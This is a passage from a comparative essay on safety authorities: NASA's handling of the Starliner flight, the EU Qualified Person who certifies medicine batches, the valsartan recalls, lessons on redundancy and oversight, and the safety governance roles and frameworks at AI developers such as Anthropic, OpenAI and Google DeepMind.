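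At the review on 24 August, every organisation that NASA polled wanted Starliner to return empty. According to SpacePolicyOnline, these included the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, the commercial crew programme itself and all three technical authorities. Starliner landed empty in September. On the way down, a thruster in the crew capsule failed, and anyone on board would have died if its one remaining backup had failed too. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

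In February 2026, NASA published a 312-page investigation that made the process look much worse than the evidence above, which alone would suggest that the reforms after Columbia had worked. An independent team had interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes some of them on the meetings about the Starliner crew's return. "There was yelling in meetings," one said, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Strong personalities in the programme and at Boeing presented data so optimistically that some colleagues took it for lobbying. Disagreeing felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Boeing should have had to show that Starliner was safe, but some people thought they had to show that it was unsafe, as engineers had to before both shuttle accidents.

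These are memories of a stressful summer, collected months later, and the investigators also found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout. The management scholar Roberto (2026) saw a familiar pattern of silence and dismissed concerns. That description fits only in part, because those who doubted Starliner spoke up and eventually got the decision they wanted. The formal dissent process may have started too late to help them. It begins once there is a decision to oppose, and most of the pressure came earlier, in meetings about what the data meant.

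The decision to launch is harder to defend. Tests before 2019 had shown that the thrusters could exceed their qualified temperature limits. Thrusters then failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. The inquiries into those flights often stopped before finding the root cause, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating. This is the same sequence Vaughan described, and the technical authorities did not stop it.

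This may be partly because NASA took a "hands-off approach" to its contractors in the early years of the programme and never obtained enough data about the spacecraft, which the investigators identified as one of three root causes. Engineers' authority over requirements is of limited use if they cannot tell whether a thruster meets them. The other root causes were poor systems engineering at Boeing and NASA's wish to have two companies that could carry crews. NASA admitted that it had let this wish influence engineering decisions. The Columbia board had concentrated on schedule and cost, but a programme can also take risks to keep a supplier in business.

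Isaacman (2026) told NASA staff in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that advocacy for the Starliner programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds". He became administrator after the flight and was criticising his predecessors' decisions, but he blamed NASA as well as Boeing. He said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the faults.

Isaacman also declared the flight a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. The category covers any loss of controlled flight and any damage above $2 million, so it does not by itself mean the crew nearly died, but it does require an independent investigation. NASA had not applied it in 2024, and he wrote that the commercial crew programme at first investigated itself. The independent team did not start until February 2025, eight months after the thrusters failed.

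The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had criticised this delay at its public meeting in December 2025. Congress created the panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and it reviews NASA's safety from outside but can only advise. Its judgment has varied. In 1985, it warned NASA to stop treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle, but in 1996 it found no unacceptable risk in a plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor. The Columbia board later blamed this arrangement for weakening safety oversight.

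On Starliner, panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, argued that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after docking, so that everyone knew who would decide on the crew's return and how. For a similar reason, the Columbia board had wanted an independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. A programme that can label a failure as something milder may also be able to choose who investigates it.

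## The Qualified Person who releases medicines in Europe

In the European Union, nobody may sell a batch of medicine until a named expert, the Qualified Person, has certified in a register that it meets the legal requirements. Until then, the batch stays in quarantine, and even the head of the company cannot release it. By contrast, NASA's administrator went ahead with the launch of the shuttle Discovery in 2006 even though the agency's chief engineer and safety chief had both refused to endorse the flight.

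A batch is the output of one production run, which might be half a million tablets. Each batch needs its own certificate, so Qualified Persons use their power routinely. A refusal also costs less than cancelling a shuttle flight, because the company loses one batch but can keep making the product.

### The Qualified Person in law

The role dates from a 1975 directive, and the current rules are in Directive 2001/83/EC (consolidated version, EUR-Lex 2019). Under article 41, a company cannot get the licence it needs to manufacture medicines without at least one Qualified Person. Article 48 requires the company to have one available "permanently and continuously". Silicon Valley Bank operated for eight months without a chief risk officer, whereas a medicine manufacturer without a Qualified Person could keep making tablets but could not sell any new batches.

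Article 49 requires a Qualified Person to have a university degree, normally of at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. They also need two years' experience of analysing and testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, although a longer degree can reduce this to as little as six months. National regulators interpret the experience requirement differently. According to *Authority uses Margin of Interpretation regarding Qualification as QP*, Denmark accepts work in production or quality assurance, unlike Germany and other EU countries.

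Article 51 requires the Qualified Person to ensure that each batch made in the EU was manufactured and checked in accordance with national law and the marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's approval of that medicine. A batch from outside the EU must also undergo a full laboratory analysis in a member state, unless an agreement between the EU and the exporting country waives this. The Qualified Person then certifies the batch in the register, which must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

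Article 52 requires member states to ensure that Qualified Persons do their duty, through either administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. Member states may also suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings for failing in that duty begin.

### What the signature covers

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, explains how to apply these articles. Qualified Persons must personally ensure only that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra requirements of national law, and that the register records the certificate. They are responsible for 21 other points but may delegate this work to trained staff or outside firms.

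Qualified Persons may delegate most of the substantive checks. For example, the ingredients must come from the sources named in the marketing authorisation, someone must have audited the factories, and the production records must be complete. The test results must meet the specification, which is the authorisation's list of tests and acceptable limits. Any investigation that concerns the batch must have gone far enough to support certification.

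One person could not check all this alone, since a medicine may pass through factories in several countries. Each manufacturing site in the EU must have a Qualified Person, who confirms in writing that the site did its part correctly. The Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch may rely on these confirmations, and on audits by outside firms if someone has formally assessed and approved the audit reports. The Commission accepts that Qualified Persons have to rely on the company's quality system, but expects them to have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

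That assurance can be weak. A busy Qualified Person may know a distant factory only from an audit report, much as the auditors at Davis-Besse relied on a written report about the reactor head. Even so, whoever signs the certificate declares that "all the manufacturing stages" fully complied with the rules, including stages they have never seen.

For certain blood products and immunological medicines, a marketing authorisation may also require an official authority to release each batch. The Qualified Person still has to certify these batches.

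### From production record to refusal

Suppose a company in Ireland makes blood pressure tablets with an active ingredient from India. Workers record each step as they mix the ingredient into granules, dry them and press them into tablets. The company's laboratory tests a sample. A contractor in Spain packs the tablets, and its Qualified Person confirms that the packing followed the two companies' agreement.

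The file then goes to the Qualified Person in Ireland. The audit of the Indian factory is recent and the laboratory results are within limits, but the production record shows that the dryer ran ten minutes longer than the marketing authorisation allows.

Under Annex 16, a Qualified Person can still certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the ingredients and the finished medicine meet their specifications and a risk assessment concludes that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. The company must investigate thoroughly and correct the cause. In this example, engineers find a faulty timer and replace it, and earlier studies show that the granules tolerate an extra hour of drying. The Qualified Person signs the certificate and asks the laboratory to retest stored tablets from the batch over the following years.

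Now suppose the dryer's temperature sensor failed for 40 minutes instead. The tablets pass every test, and the production director wants to ship them because pharmacies are running short. But nobody knows how hot the granules became. Heat could have turned some of the active ingredient into substances the laboratory does not test for, and the sampled tablets may not have come from the hottest part of the dryer. The company cannot show that the effect was negligible, so the Qualified Person refuses to certify the batch. The tablets stay in quarantine, behind a locked door or a block in the stock system, and the company will probably destroy them.

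The company had to show that the deviation did not matter, so the Qualified Person did not have to show that the tablets were dangerous, the way NASA's engineers once had to show that the shuttle was. If the tablets had failed a test in the specification, the Qualified Person would have had no discretion to accept them.

Annex 16 also makes it harder for a deviation to become normal. The allowance covers only unexpected deviations, so a company that wants to keep drying its granules for longer may have to ask the regulator to change the marketing authorisation. NASA's shuttle managers, by contrast, could keep waiving their own requirements for years.

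### How independent the Qualified Person is

The manufacturer typically employs the Qualified Person or hires one as a contractor. Articles 48 to 52 do not regulate the Qualified Person's pay or require anyone outside management to approve their dismissal. International principles recommend such approval before a bank dismisses its chief risk officer. A manufacturer who has the right qualifications may act as their own Qualified Person, and then profits from selling the medicines they certify.

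The Qualified Person's personal duty offsets some of the employer's power over them. Article 51 imposes the duty "without prejudice to" the Qualified Person's relationship with the manufacturer, which suggests that an order from the employer is no excuse for signing. Qualified Persons also have reason to be cautious because they may lose a job for refusing a batch, but may be unable to work as a Qualified Person anywhere if they wrongly certify one. With a science degree and the required experience, they can probably find another employer more easily than they can recover from a suspension.

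A company that dismisses its only Qualified Person cannot sell new batches until it finds a replacement. Any company that replaces a Qualified Person unexpectedly must tell the regulator immediately. The directive does not require a reason, but an inspector can ask for one. The company must also give the Qualified Person the facilities they need to do the job, so a manager who withholds records or laboratory time is breaking the law.

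The signature requirement probably protects the Qualified Person more than any of these rules does. A Qualified Person who is unsure about a batch can leave it unsigned without having to confront anyone.

Managers can still apply pressure. Large manufacturers may have several Qualified Persons, and nothing in articles 48 to 52 or Annex 16 prevents a manager from taking a batch that one has refused to another, although the second would have to take personal responsibility for it. Less obviously, managers can influence the risk assessment. Whether a deviation has a "negligible" effect can be a matter of judgment, and the staff who know most about the dryer may work for the production director.

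Some of the pressure to release a batch comes from concern for patients, not greed. When a medicine is in short supply, refusing it can also harm patients, so a Qualified Person who refuses too readily may not make anyone safer.

The public can learn little about how Qualified Persons respond to such pressure. The register must list the batches they certify, but article 51 does not require them to report the batches they refuse. Inspectors may find a refusal in the company's records, but outsiders cannot tell whether a manufacturer's Qualified Person never needs to refuse a batch or is afraid to.

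### The American quality control unit

American law gives a similar power to a department. *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished medicines, including medicines that a contractor makes for it. The eCFR's *Production record review* also requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records.

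A department can keep working when someone resigns or falls ill, and its members can combine their expertise. Managers may also find it harder to pressure a whole department than one person. But the rule on quality control units does not require any particular degree or make a named individual answerable for each batch. The company decides who in the unit makes the decision, and can move that person to another job without leaving the unit vacant. People can also use shared responsibility as an excuse, as they did at British banks.

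Under the text in FindLaw's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, the American unit approves or rejects any specification that affects a medicine's identity, strength, quality or purity. The European directive does not expressly give the Qualified Person this power. A Qualified Person certifies that a batch complies with a marketing authorisation whose specification is already fixed. The difference matters when the specification omits a test that turns out to be necessary.

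### The valsartan recalls

Valsartan is a medicine for high blood pressure, one of a group called sartans. In 2018, nitrosamines, chemicals that can cause cancer, were found in batches of the active ingredient from a Chinese manufacturer. *Sartan Medicinal Products* records that the European Commission started a formal review of valsartan medicines on 5 July 2018. Companies recalled the affected tablets.

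Qualified Persons had been certifying contaminated tablets for years. In slides from November 2019, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) estimated the extra cancer risk for patients who took tablets with the highest levels of one nitrosamine from 2011 to 2015 and of another from 2012 to 2018. It calculated a theoretical 29.5 extra cases per 100,000 patients, or about one in 3,400. This is small compared with the lifetime risk of cancer from all causes, which the agency put at one in two, and most patients presumably had less exposure than this worst case. But millions of people take medicines for high blood pressure, so even a small extra risk matters.

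The tablets had met their specifications, which did not include a test for nitrosamines. EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* explains that nobody had previously recognised these chemicals as potential impurities in sartans. More independence would not have helped the Qualified Persons, because nothing in their files gave them grounds to object. A second analysis in Europe would have used the same specification and missed the contaminant.

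At least one of Boeing's delegated engineers had asked about the sensor that later failed, but the people who certified valsartan had no reason to suspect a problem. A certificate is only as reliable as the specification it is based on, and the same would be true of a signature required before the release of an AI model.

The American quality control unit's authority over specifications would have helped only if somebody in the unit had thought of nitrosamines. The most likely person to do so was a chemist studying how the active ingredient was made, not someone reviewing routine test results. In early 2019, the EMA asked companies for this kind of study, a review of their manufacturing processes for ways nitrosamines could form. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) describes how regulators later found the chemicals in other medicines. Regulators reviewed ranitidine, a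 drug that reduces stomach acid, and eventually all medicines for human use.

The recommendations from the lessons-learned exercise included clarifying the responsibilities of the companies involved in making a medicine and amending the guidance on impurities and good manufacturing practice. Others covered managing impurities after they are found, informing patients and doctors, and cooperating with regulators abroad. This emphasis was sensible because the main failure was a lack of knowledge. Once regulators had set limits for nitrosamines, Qualified Persons could refuse batches that exceeded them.

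### The reform of EU medicines law

The EU is now replacing the 2001 directive. EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached political agreement on 11 December 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that Directive 2026/2649 enters into force on 23 December 2026 and that most of the reform will apply from December 2028.

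A February compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets out what negotiators agreed for the Qualified Person, although the published directive may differ in detail. Each batch still needs a certificate. The Qualified Person must live and work in the EU and have experience appropriate to the kinds of medicine they certify, so someone who has worked only with tablets should not certify gene therapies. The other qualification rules move to an annex. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* comments that they "do not bring a real relief", presumably for companies that struggle to recruit.

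Under the compromise text, a suspension applies to all the manufacturing licences concerned. A contractor suspended over one client's medicines therefore could not keep certifying batches for the others. This makes it riskier to certify a batch carelessly, particularly for people who work for several manufacturers.

The largest change concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which a company makes medicines at small sites close to patients, under the control of a central site. Ropes & Gray's *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains that this suits personalised medicines and treatments with a short shelf life. The Qualified Person at the central site must supervise the smaller sites, audit them regularly and sometimes visit them in person. The company must provide resources in proportion to the number of sites and the amount of work they do.

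The Qualified Person must also tell the regulators without undue delay about any situation at a decentralised site that affects the quality or safety of its medicines. This duty would make it harder for a manufacturer to keep a problem from them. Boeing's delegated engineers had no comparable duty to tell the FAA about their doubts.

But supervising production could weaken the Qualified Person's independence, much as approving loans can weaken a bank risk officer's independence. With dozens of such sites, the Qualified Person would also depend even more on other people's records.

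## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The head of a drug company cannot order a Qualified Person to certify a batch of medicine. Most other safety authorities have less power over their employers. Where national rules differ, the table describes the version named in its first column.

| Authority | Power | Holder | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Who can overrule | Legal backing | Evidence that it works |
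|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority (US offshore) | Halt a dangerous job | Any worker | Nobody appoints; the employer hires and fires | Employer | The person with ultimate work authority, who must record the restart | Federal rule requires procedures but gives a dismissed worker no remedy | Weak: surveys, one small field study, accident reports |
| Nuclear safety committee (Britain) | Advise managers | At least seven members | Operator; the regulator can reject a member | Operator | Managers, who must give the regulator their reasons | Site licence | Very weak: mainly the failure of similar American bodies |
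| Bank chief risk officer (EU) | Monitor risk and warn the board; sometimes veto a deal | One senior person | Bank; removal needs the board's approval | Bank | Chief executive or board | EU directive | Mixed: three American studies with data from 2010 or earlier |
| Accountable manager (EU airlines) | Fund safety measures; stop flights | Usually the chief executive | Airline; the regulator approves the choice | Airline | Board or regulator | EU regulation | Weak for crashes, better for everyday injuries |
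| Boeing's delegated engineers | Certify that designs comply | About 1,500 employees during MAX development | Boeing selects; the FAA approves and can remove | Boeing | FAA | Federal law, which bans interference | Disputed: few deaths in the US, two crashes abroad |
| NASA's technical authority | Refuse waivers; dissent | Three chiefs and their staff | NASA | NASA, separately from the programmes | Administrator | NASA policy | Weak: a few well-documented decisions |
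| Qualified Person (EU) | Certify each batch | A named expert | Manufacturer; member states can suspend | Manufacturer | Nobody, but another Qualified Person could certify the batch | EU directive, which imposes a personal duty | Weak: refusals are rarely public |

The organisation under scrutiny pays for the safety authority in every case. NASA at least keeps programme managers from controlling the money, but they and the safety authority work for the same administrator.

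The powers that are hardest to override tend to cover the smallest decisions. A Qualified Person can block one batch, and some risk officers can refuse one loan, but neither can veto the company's strategy. The accountable manager has broader power, but only because that person usually runs the airline already. Companies can more easily hand over a decision when a mistaken refusal would do them little harm, so a long record of routine refusals is weak evidence that an authority could stop something the company badly wants.

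### Many holders or one

Everyone on an oil rig has stop-work authority, whereas a bank has one chief risk officer. If many people hold a power, some will be close to the hazard, and the organisation does not lose the power when one of them resigns. But each may wait for somebody else to act, as people did around the leaking pipe at Richmond. A sole holder has less excuse to wait but is easier to remove.

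Workers also need to understand a hazard before they can stop it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) called stop-work rules a "weak substitute" for involving workers in preventing major accidents. Most frontline workers on the Deepwater Horizon said they were comfortable identifying the hazards they faced, but their supervisors were less confident that they could, and one person explained that "they don't know what they don't know."

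Under British offshore law, workers elect safety representatives, who can inspect equipment, investigate complaints and go to the regulator if managers do not deal with an unsafe activity. American miners can also choose a representative, who can request a government inspection. In both systems, the people exposed to the danger choose who speaks for them, which happens in none of the seven cases. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought elections would help workers overcome their fear of retaliation. This seems likely, although a representative still depends on colleagues to mention what worries them.

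### A halt or a signature

A required signature makes the people who want to proceed produce the evidence, whereas a right to stop work relies on a worker with doubts to interrupt the job. But a signature needs a natural checkpoint, such as a finished batch or a completed design. Drilling a well takes weeks, and conditions can change between checkpoints. A signature also covers only what people knew when they gave it. The 737 MAX and the contaminated valsartan both had valid certificates, and regulators or companies had to withdraw them from use when new evidence appeared. An organisation that requires a signature at the start therefore still needs someone who can stop the work or withdraw the product later.

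People who sign approvals can also become attached to their decisions. Giving them a right to refuse without a duty to approve would avoid some of this problem, but somebody must eventually take responsibility for going ahead.

### Outside management or at its head

Banks and NASA try to separate the people who judge safety from the people who are responsible for profit or schedule, whereas aviation regulators make the head of the airline, called the accountable manager, responsible for both. An independent specialist can disagree with the chief executive but may have no money to fix anything. The accountable manager has that money, but nobody on the staff can force that person to spend it on a repair.

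A company could combine the two approaches by making its chief executive personally responsible for safety and giving an independent official the right to object. The chief executive could then no longer plead ignorance, and the official would not have to run the business. Britain's bank rules come close to this by making both the chief executive and the risk officer answerable to the regulators. The arrangement still depends on the official recognising the danger and responding forcefully, and the risk staff who handled Archegos did not respond forcefully enough.

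### What it costs to overrule

In almost every case, someone can overrule the holder of safety authority, but how far they must account for the decision varies. Lehman's managers could raise a risk limit without explaining it publicly, whereas NASA's administrator had to defend the launch of Discovery in public. The offshore and British nuclear rules fall in between because they require a written record or an explanation to the regulator.

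Disclosure preserves the manager's right to decide but makes it harder to ignore a warning casually. It is especially useful for large decisions, over which few organisations would grant an absolute veto. But someone has to act on the disclosure, and the SEC failed to act on Lehman's risk figures.

### How these authorities fail

The most common failure in these cases is that nobody uses the power. On the Deepwater Horizon and at Davis-Besse, people who could have objected mostly convinced themselves that the situation was acceptable. At Richmond, some were worried but deferred to others.

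Fear can also keep people quiet. According to the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018), a safety culture review shortly before the Deepwater Horizon disaster found that only 46.3% of workers felt they could report a risky situation without fear of reprisal if they had caused it. One worker had seen colleagues lose their jobs after someone filed a bad report about them. The question was about people's own mistakes, so the figure may overstate how much they feared stopping someone else's work. On the day of the blowout, people on the rig were celebrating its record-low injury rates, which may have made the wider danger easier to overlook.

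Sometimes managers receive a warning and overrule it, as Lehman's managers did when they exceeded the bank's risk limits. Many reforms address this by making risk officers harder to dismiss or giving engineers a route of appeal. These reforms are less useful when the person with safety authority agrees with the managers or does not notice the danger.

An authority can also lose its staff or money, as the safety engineering group at Davis-Besse did. NASA may now face a similar problem. In a report NASA published in February 2026, its outside safety panel listed technical authority, the workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that cuts would reduce the agency's staff to the lowest level since 1960. NASA may need fewer people overall because private companies now do work it once did itself,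 but it still needs enough engineers to judge what those companies deliver.

Vacancies like the one at Silicon Valley Bank are easier to prevent. A company will fill a post quickly if it cannot sell anything until it does, as with the Qualified Person.

Finally, an authority may come to serve the people it should check, like the delegated engineer who approved Boeing's plan for describing MCAS. Outsiders have trouble detecting this, because a reviewer who approves everything may just be reviewing good work.

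### Independence and knowledge

Moving reviewers further from managers may prevent capture, but it also makes it harder for reviewers to know what is going on. David Woods faced this problem when congressional staff checking NASA's plans after the Columbia accident asked him how to design a safety organisation. In *How to Design a Safety Organization* (2006), he proposed that it should be independent, involved, informed and informative.

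He called an organisation independent if it could challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk. An involved organisation takes part in everyday decisions, for example by owning technical standards, granting waivers and deciding what counts as an anomaly. It is informed if it actively finds out how people really do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine. It is informative if it uses this knowledge to change how managers see the risk and where they spend money.

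Woods acknowledged that these requirements conflict. If a group regularly challenges managers, they may exclude it from decisions and keep it busy counting things that do not matter. Placing the group near the top of the organisation can make this worse by distancing it from the work. A group that helps with everyday decisions may instead adopt the priorities of the people it works with. The outside board and the safety engineers at Davis-Besse had roughly these two weaknesses.

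Woods described another trap as "cold water and an empty gun". A safety group pours cold water on a project by raising doubts that delay it. If managers then ask how to reduce the danger without missing their deadline, and the group has nothing to offer, it gradually loses influence. He therefore wanted the group to have its own money, independent of the managers it challenges, to spend on measures such as training people to respond to anomalies. The group's leaders should also answer to somebody outside the normal chain of command.

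None of the seven authorities has all of this. NASA's authority has separate funding and takes part in everyday decisions, but its chiefs still work for the administrator. An accountable manager can pay for improvements but is not independent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists the safety panel's principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and committed leaders. The list does not include good information, although adequate resources would help to obtain it.

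Woods based his proposal on accident investigations and research on how people make decisions, not on a comparison of safety organisations that had passed or failed his tests. He supported it with Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and irrigation, which found that several overlapping authorities can manage a shared resource better than a single authority giving orders. The analogy is suggestive, but fishermen can see their catches shrinking, whereas a safety margin may disappear without anyone noticing.

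### When another layer does not help

Overlapping authorities can also weaken each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Norman (2004) summarises his three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*.

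Layers of review may fail together. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of all faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in a hundred will get past both. But if both rely on the same mistaken report, like the one the auditors used at Davis-Besse, the second reviewer adds almost nothing.

People may also put in less effort when they know that others are checking. Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after reviews by more than 100 people missed switches that had been installed upside down. He suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the mistake, but does not have evidence that a smaller group would have found it.

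Sagan's other concern was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. Banks may have done this when they increased their use of risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers.

Sagan's argument depends on how strong these effects are. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) re-examined an example in which one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and every additional guard makes each of them 15 percentage points less effective. If any one guard can stop the attack, the chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of guards and p is the effectiveness of each. Two guards have an 84% chance, but four have only 76%, and six have none.

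Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value instead of by 15 percentage points. The chance of success then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a 5% reduction, the chance approaches 100%. Bunn thought the original version implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and noted that no public data showed which curve was right.

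Adding people can also make each person more effective. Bunn noted that a larger force can require two guards for critical tasks, which makes it harder for a traitor to act alone. A second safety reviewer might similarly give a hesitant colleague the confidence to object.

Later work has not settled the question. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three concerns, but a simulation cannot establish how strong these effects are in a real organisation. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start by assessing the risks.

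Sagan's warning still helps in choosing what kind of layer to add. Another committee that reads the same summary will probably achieve little, but an inspector who watches the videotape could find something new. Norman added that dedicated workers will defeat a safety measure that keeps them from doing their job. The water crews who ticked impossible items on their checklists did much the same.

### Accidents that did not happen

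Most of these reforms followed a disaster. This helped to overcome resistance, but it also led reformers to concentrate on the last accident and change many things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, for example, the United States created a new offshore regulator, made safety management systems compulsory and tightened the rules on controlling wells. Companies also improved their training and closed more than 1,800 older wells in shallow water.

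The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) found that the offshore industry had become better at managing the risk of catastrophe, and attributed improvements in training and worker empowerment partly to rules that included stop-work authority. But this was the committee's judgement. Trends in the regulator's data on process safety incidents were inconclusive, and the industry's safety data were not good enough to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Companies that produced 92% of offshore oil and gas were voluntarily sharing safety data, but the programme did not yet calculate incident rates, for example per hour worked, so a fall in incidents could just mean that people worked less.

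Even good data would take a long time to show an effect, because disasters are rare. If each of the 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents had carried a one-in-100 chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would have had about a 42% chance of completing them all safely. A safety authority that made no difference could therefore appear successful for years, and one that halved the risk could appear to have failed after one accident.

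Even when an intervention prevents harm, there is usually no proof that it did. If a Qualified Person has a suspect batch destroyed, nobody learns whether it would have harmed a patient. A thruster failed during Starliner's empty return, but that does not prove that the decision to keep the crew off saved lives, because the backup worked and a crew would probably have survived. Managers who count only the cost of delays can easily conclude that their safety staff are too cautious.

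A clean record can also hide near misses. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan as writing that the American military controlled its nuclear weapons during the Cold War "with less success than we knew", but with more than anyone should have expected. Outsiders who knew only that no weapon had accidentally detonated would have judged the system too favourably.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same record. After the MAX crashes, an expert committee found the FAA's certification process effective and opposed dismantling delegation, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The House committee thought the FAA had delegated too much. The experts gave more weight to aviation's overall safety, while the House investigators gave more weight to how the process had handled one aircraft. Neither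 approach shows how many accidents would have happened under a different system.

Researchers can instead measure things like how often people use their authority and how often managers overrule them. But better behaviour may not mean fewer accidents. Havinga and colleagues report that some training programmes made aviation staff more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises, but that studies of the broader type of training had not found that it improved safety.

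Bunn recommended testing guards with mock attacks, since real ones are too rare to provide much data. Other industries could give reviewers a file with a hidden fault and see whether they find it and refuse to sign. As Bunn cautioned about mock attacks, people who know they are being tested may try harder than usual. A mock file also cannot reproduce the pressure of a real deadline, but it would show whether reviewers know enough to recognise the fault.

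## Safety roles at AI developers today

Most of the safety posts that AI companies have publicly described are advisory, which makes them more like a nuclear review committee than a Qualified Person. The people who hold them study a new model and make a recommendation, but executives with an interest in releasing the model make the decision. One committee attached to OpenAI can halt a release, a power that two state attorneys general insisted on. Since September 2026, six companies have also promised checking teams, outside audits and board committees under an accord with the White House.

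### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer oversees its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to proceed. The officer also received employees' reports of breaches and had to tell the board about serious ones. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understands the models and, unlike Lehman's risk staff, has the standing to argue with the chief executive. But he helps lead the research that the policy could delay, and as a co-founder he presumably gains when the company grows.

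Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from model development. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of the directors. They could eventually replace directors who ignored safety, but this power is too slow and indirect to stop a particular model.

OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the leaders can reject the group's recommendations or decide without waiting for them. A British nuclear operator that did either would have to give the regulator its reasons.

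The Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made these powers a condition of not opposing the plan. The committee's chair, who may not sit on the company's board, is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

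The committee's formal power is stronger than any held by NASA's technical authorities, whom the agency's administrator can overrule. But the committee is not fully separate from the company, because most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began. The committee's members also have other jobs and learn about the models mainly from OpenAI's staff, just as the outside board at Davis-Besse relied on the plant's staff for information.

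Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior people. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 did not allow the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability until a "corporate governance body" had judged the safety case adequate, which amounts to a required signature. The framework named several bodies that might review plans for handling such a model, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, but did not make clear which would make the final decision. The people who sign therefore also run the company, as an airline's accountable manager does, but unlike the manager, they do not need a regulator's approval.

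The 2025 policies of all three companies did little to protect safety officials' jobs or pay. None required a board vote to remove a safety official, though European law requires one to remove a bank's head of risk. None limited how much of an official's pay could depend on the success of the company's products.

### What 12 safety frameworks promise

The most detailed comparison of developers' governance is a study by Stelling and colleagues, published by the non-profit SaferAI in December 2025. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they recorded the passage that supported it and suggested an improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

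Few of the frameworks described anyone like a chief risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and the other eight companies scored 0%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. The researchers also complained that they could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. This problem is at least as serious, because a risk officer who does not know who makes the decision cannot know whom to persuade.

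Companies could score much higher on governance by adopting practices from one another's frameworks. A company that combined the best feature of each framework would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest such gap in the study. The researchers suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed. If so, the low governance scores are harder to excuse than the others, since a company can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without new scientific advances.

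The study scored companies' documents, and their practice may be better or worse. Lehman would probably have scored well on a similar test in 2007, and an AI company may have a forceful safety official who does not appear in its framework. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment and record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is.

The study's criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. SaferAI was therefore comparing companies with its own idea of good practice, which includes a dedicated risk officer. The mixed evidence from banks does not establish that appointing one is enough to make a company safer.

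Some frameworks have changed since. Stelling and colleagues had already found that revisions sometimes weakened a company's commitments without a clear explanation. In February 2026, Anthropic, the highest scorer, published a third version of its policy. Anthropic had previously promised to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its competitors did. The new version drops that promise and adds regular public risk reports, some of which outsiders will review.

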